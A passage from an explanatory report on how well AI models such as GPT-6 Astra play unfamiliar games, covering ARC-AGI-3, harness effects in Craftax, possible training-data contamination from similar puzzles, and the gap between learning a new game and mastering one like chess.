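Part of the human advantage in ARC-AGI-3 may also have come from reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games without the grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The match is only rough, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in short strings of text.

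The harness also affected scores in Craftax. A basic harness gave Sol the instructions and the history of the game. A richer one kept an organised memory of plans and landmarks, and added guidance for the current floor. As Sol reasoned more, its score levelled off at about 11% with the basic harness but kept rising with the richer one, to 15.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% with the richer harness and the maximum amount of reasoning. This was a single run, which the researchers call exploratory, so the exact figure could easily have been different, but it is more than three times Sol's average under the same conditions.

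### Whether the models had practised on similar games

A model may do well on a new puzzle because its developer trained it on thousands like it. There is good evidence that something like this happened with the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received one of these puzzles as a table of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model's training data included a lot of ARC data, whether or not its developer intended this.

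Deliberate preparation is easy to automate. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. Systems built for a benchmark can also improve quickly. The winning score in the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the 2026 winners.

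The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It can refuse a harness that contains hints, but it has no direct way to check what a company put into its training data. Astra appeared more than five months after the public games, which was enough time to generate a great many imitations of them. The published results don't show whether OpenAI did so.

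Even if OpenAI did train on imitations, Astra still had to work out rules that were new to it, because the held-back games differ from the public ones. Its success would then resemble that of AdA, the XLand agent, in that wide practice in one format led to good play on new games in the same format. That would be a form of generalisation, but it would not show that broad competence makes a model good at games.

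The best evidence against this explanation comes from games in other formats. Astra's lead over Sol in Craftax suggests that its improvement was not confined to coloured puzzle grids, although Craftax has been public since 2024 and the harness included advice. In GlyphBench's standard collection of 303 text games, Qwen3.8-27B did better than the smaller and older Qwen3.5-4B on 270 and finished in a third as many turns, before either model was trained on the collection. OpenAI points to a demonstration in which Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. However, the game is only partly new because it is a sequel to a popular one, and demonstrations tend to show successes.

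Together, these results make it likely that broadly trained models have become better at unfamiliar games in general. It is uncertain how much of Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 comes from that improvement and how much comes from practice on similar puzzles. Testing the model on games in a different format, designed after it had finished training, would help to separate the two.

### Playing a new game and mastering an old one

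Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might later see Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize declined to make that claim, on the grounds that its games are deterministic, have fixed goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. ARC-AGI-3 shares most of the properties that made Go suitable for AlphaZero. The main differences are that the player must discover the rules and the goal, and gets very little practice.

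The results weaken the claim that skill at games and general competence are separate abilities. AlphaZero's networks are still the clearest support for it, because each is superhuman at a single game without being generally competent. In March 2026, language models seemed to support it too, because they could write software and prove theorems but couldn't get past the first levels of puzzles that ordinary people solved in minutes. By September the best model could get past those levels, so it has become harder to find a highly competent machine that can't learn a simple new game.

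However, learning a simple new game is a much lower standard than mastering one. ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with a median first-time player, whereas AlphaZero played chess against a program far stronger than any person. The two kinds of success probably also require different abilities. A language model has already learned the rules of chess in training, so being good at discovering rules helps little there. Playing chess well depends on looking ahead accurately, and AlphaZero's search covered far more positions than a model can consider by writing out its reasoning.

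A tournament between general-purpose models, such as those held in Kaggle's Game Arena, can rank the models but does not by itself measure how far their play is from a specialised program's. Measuring that gap would require a model to play a chess engine of known strength, under rules that state whether the model may run code. A match without code would test the model's own play, but if code were allowed, Astra might write a program to search for moves, as it did in the maze game. If that program played superhuman chess, the model would have mastered the game by using its general competence to write a program as narrow as Deep Blue.
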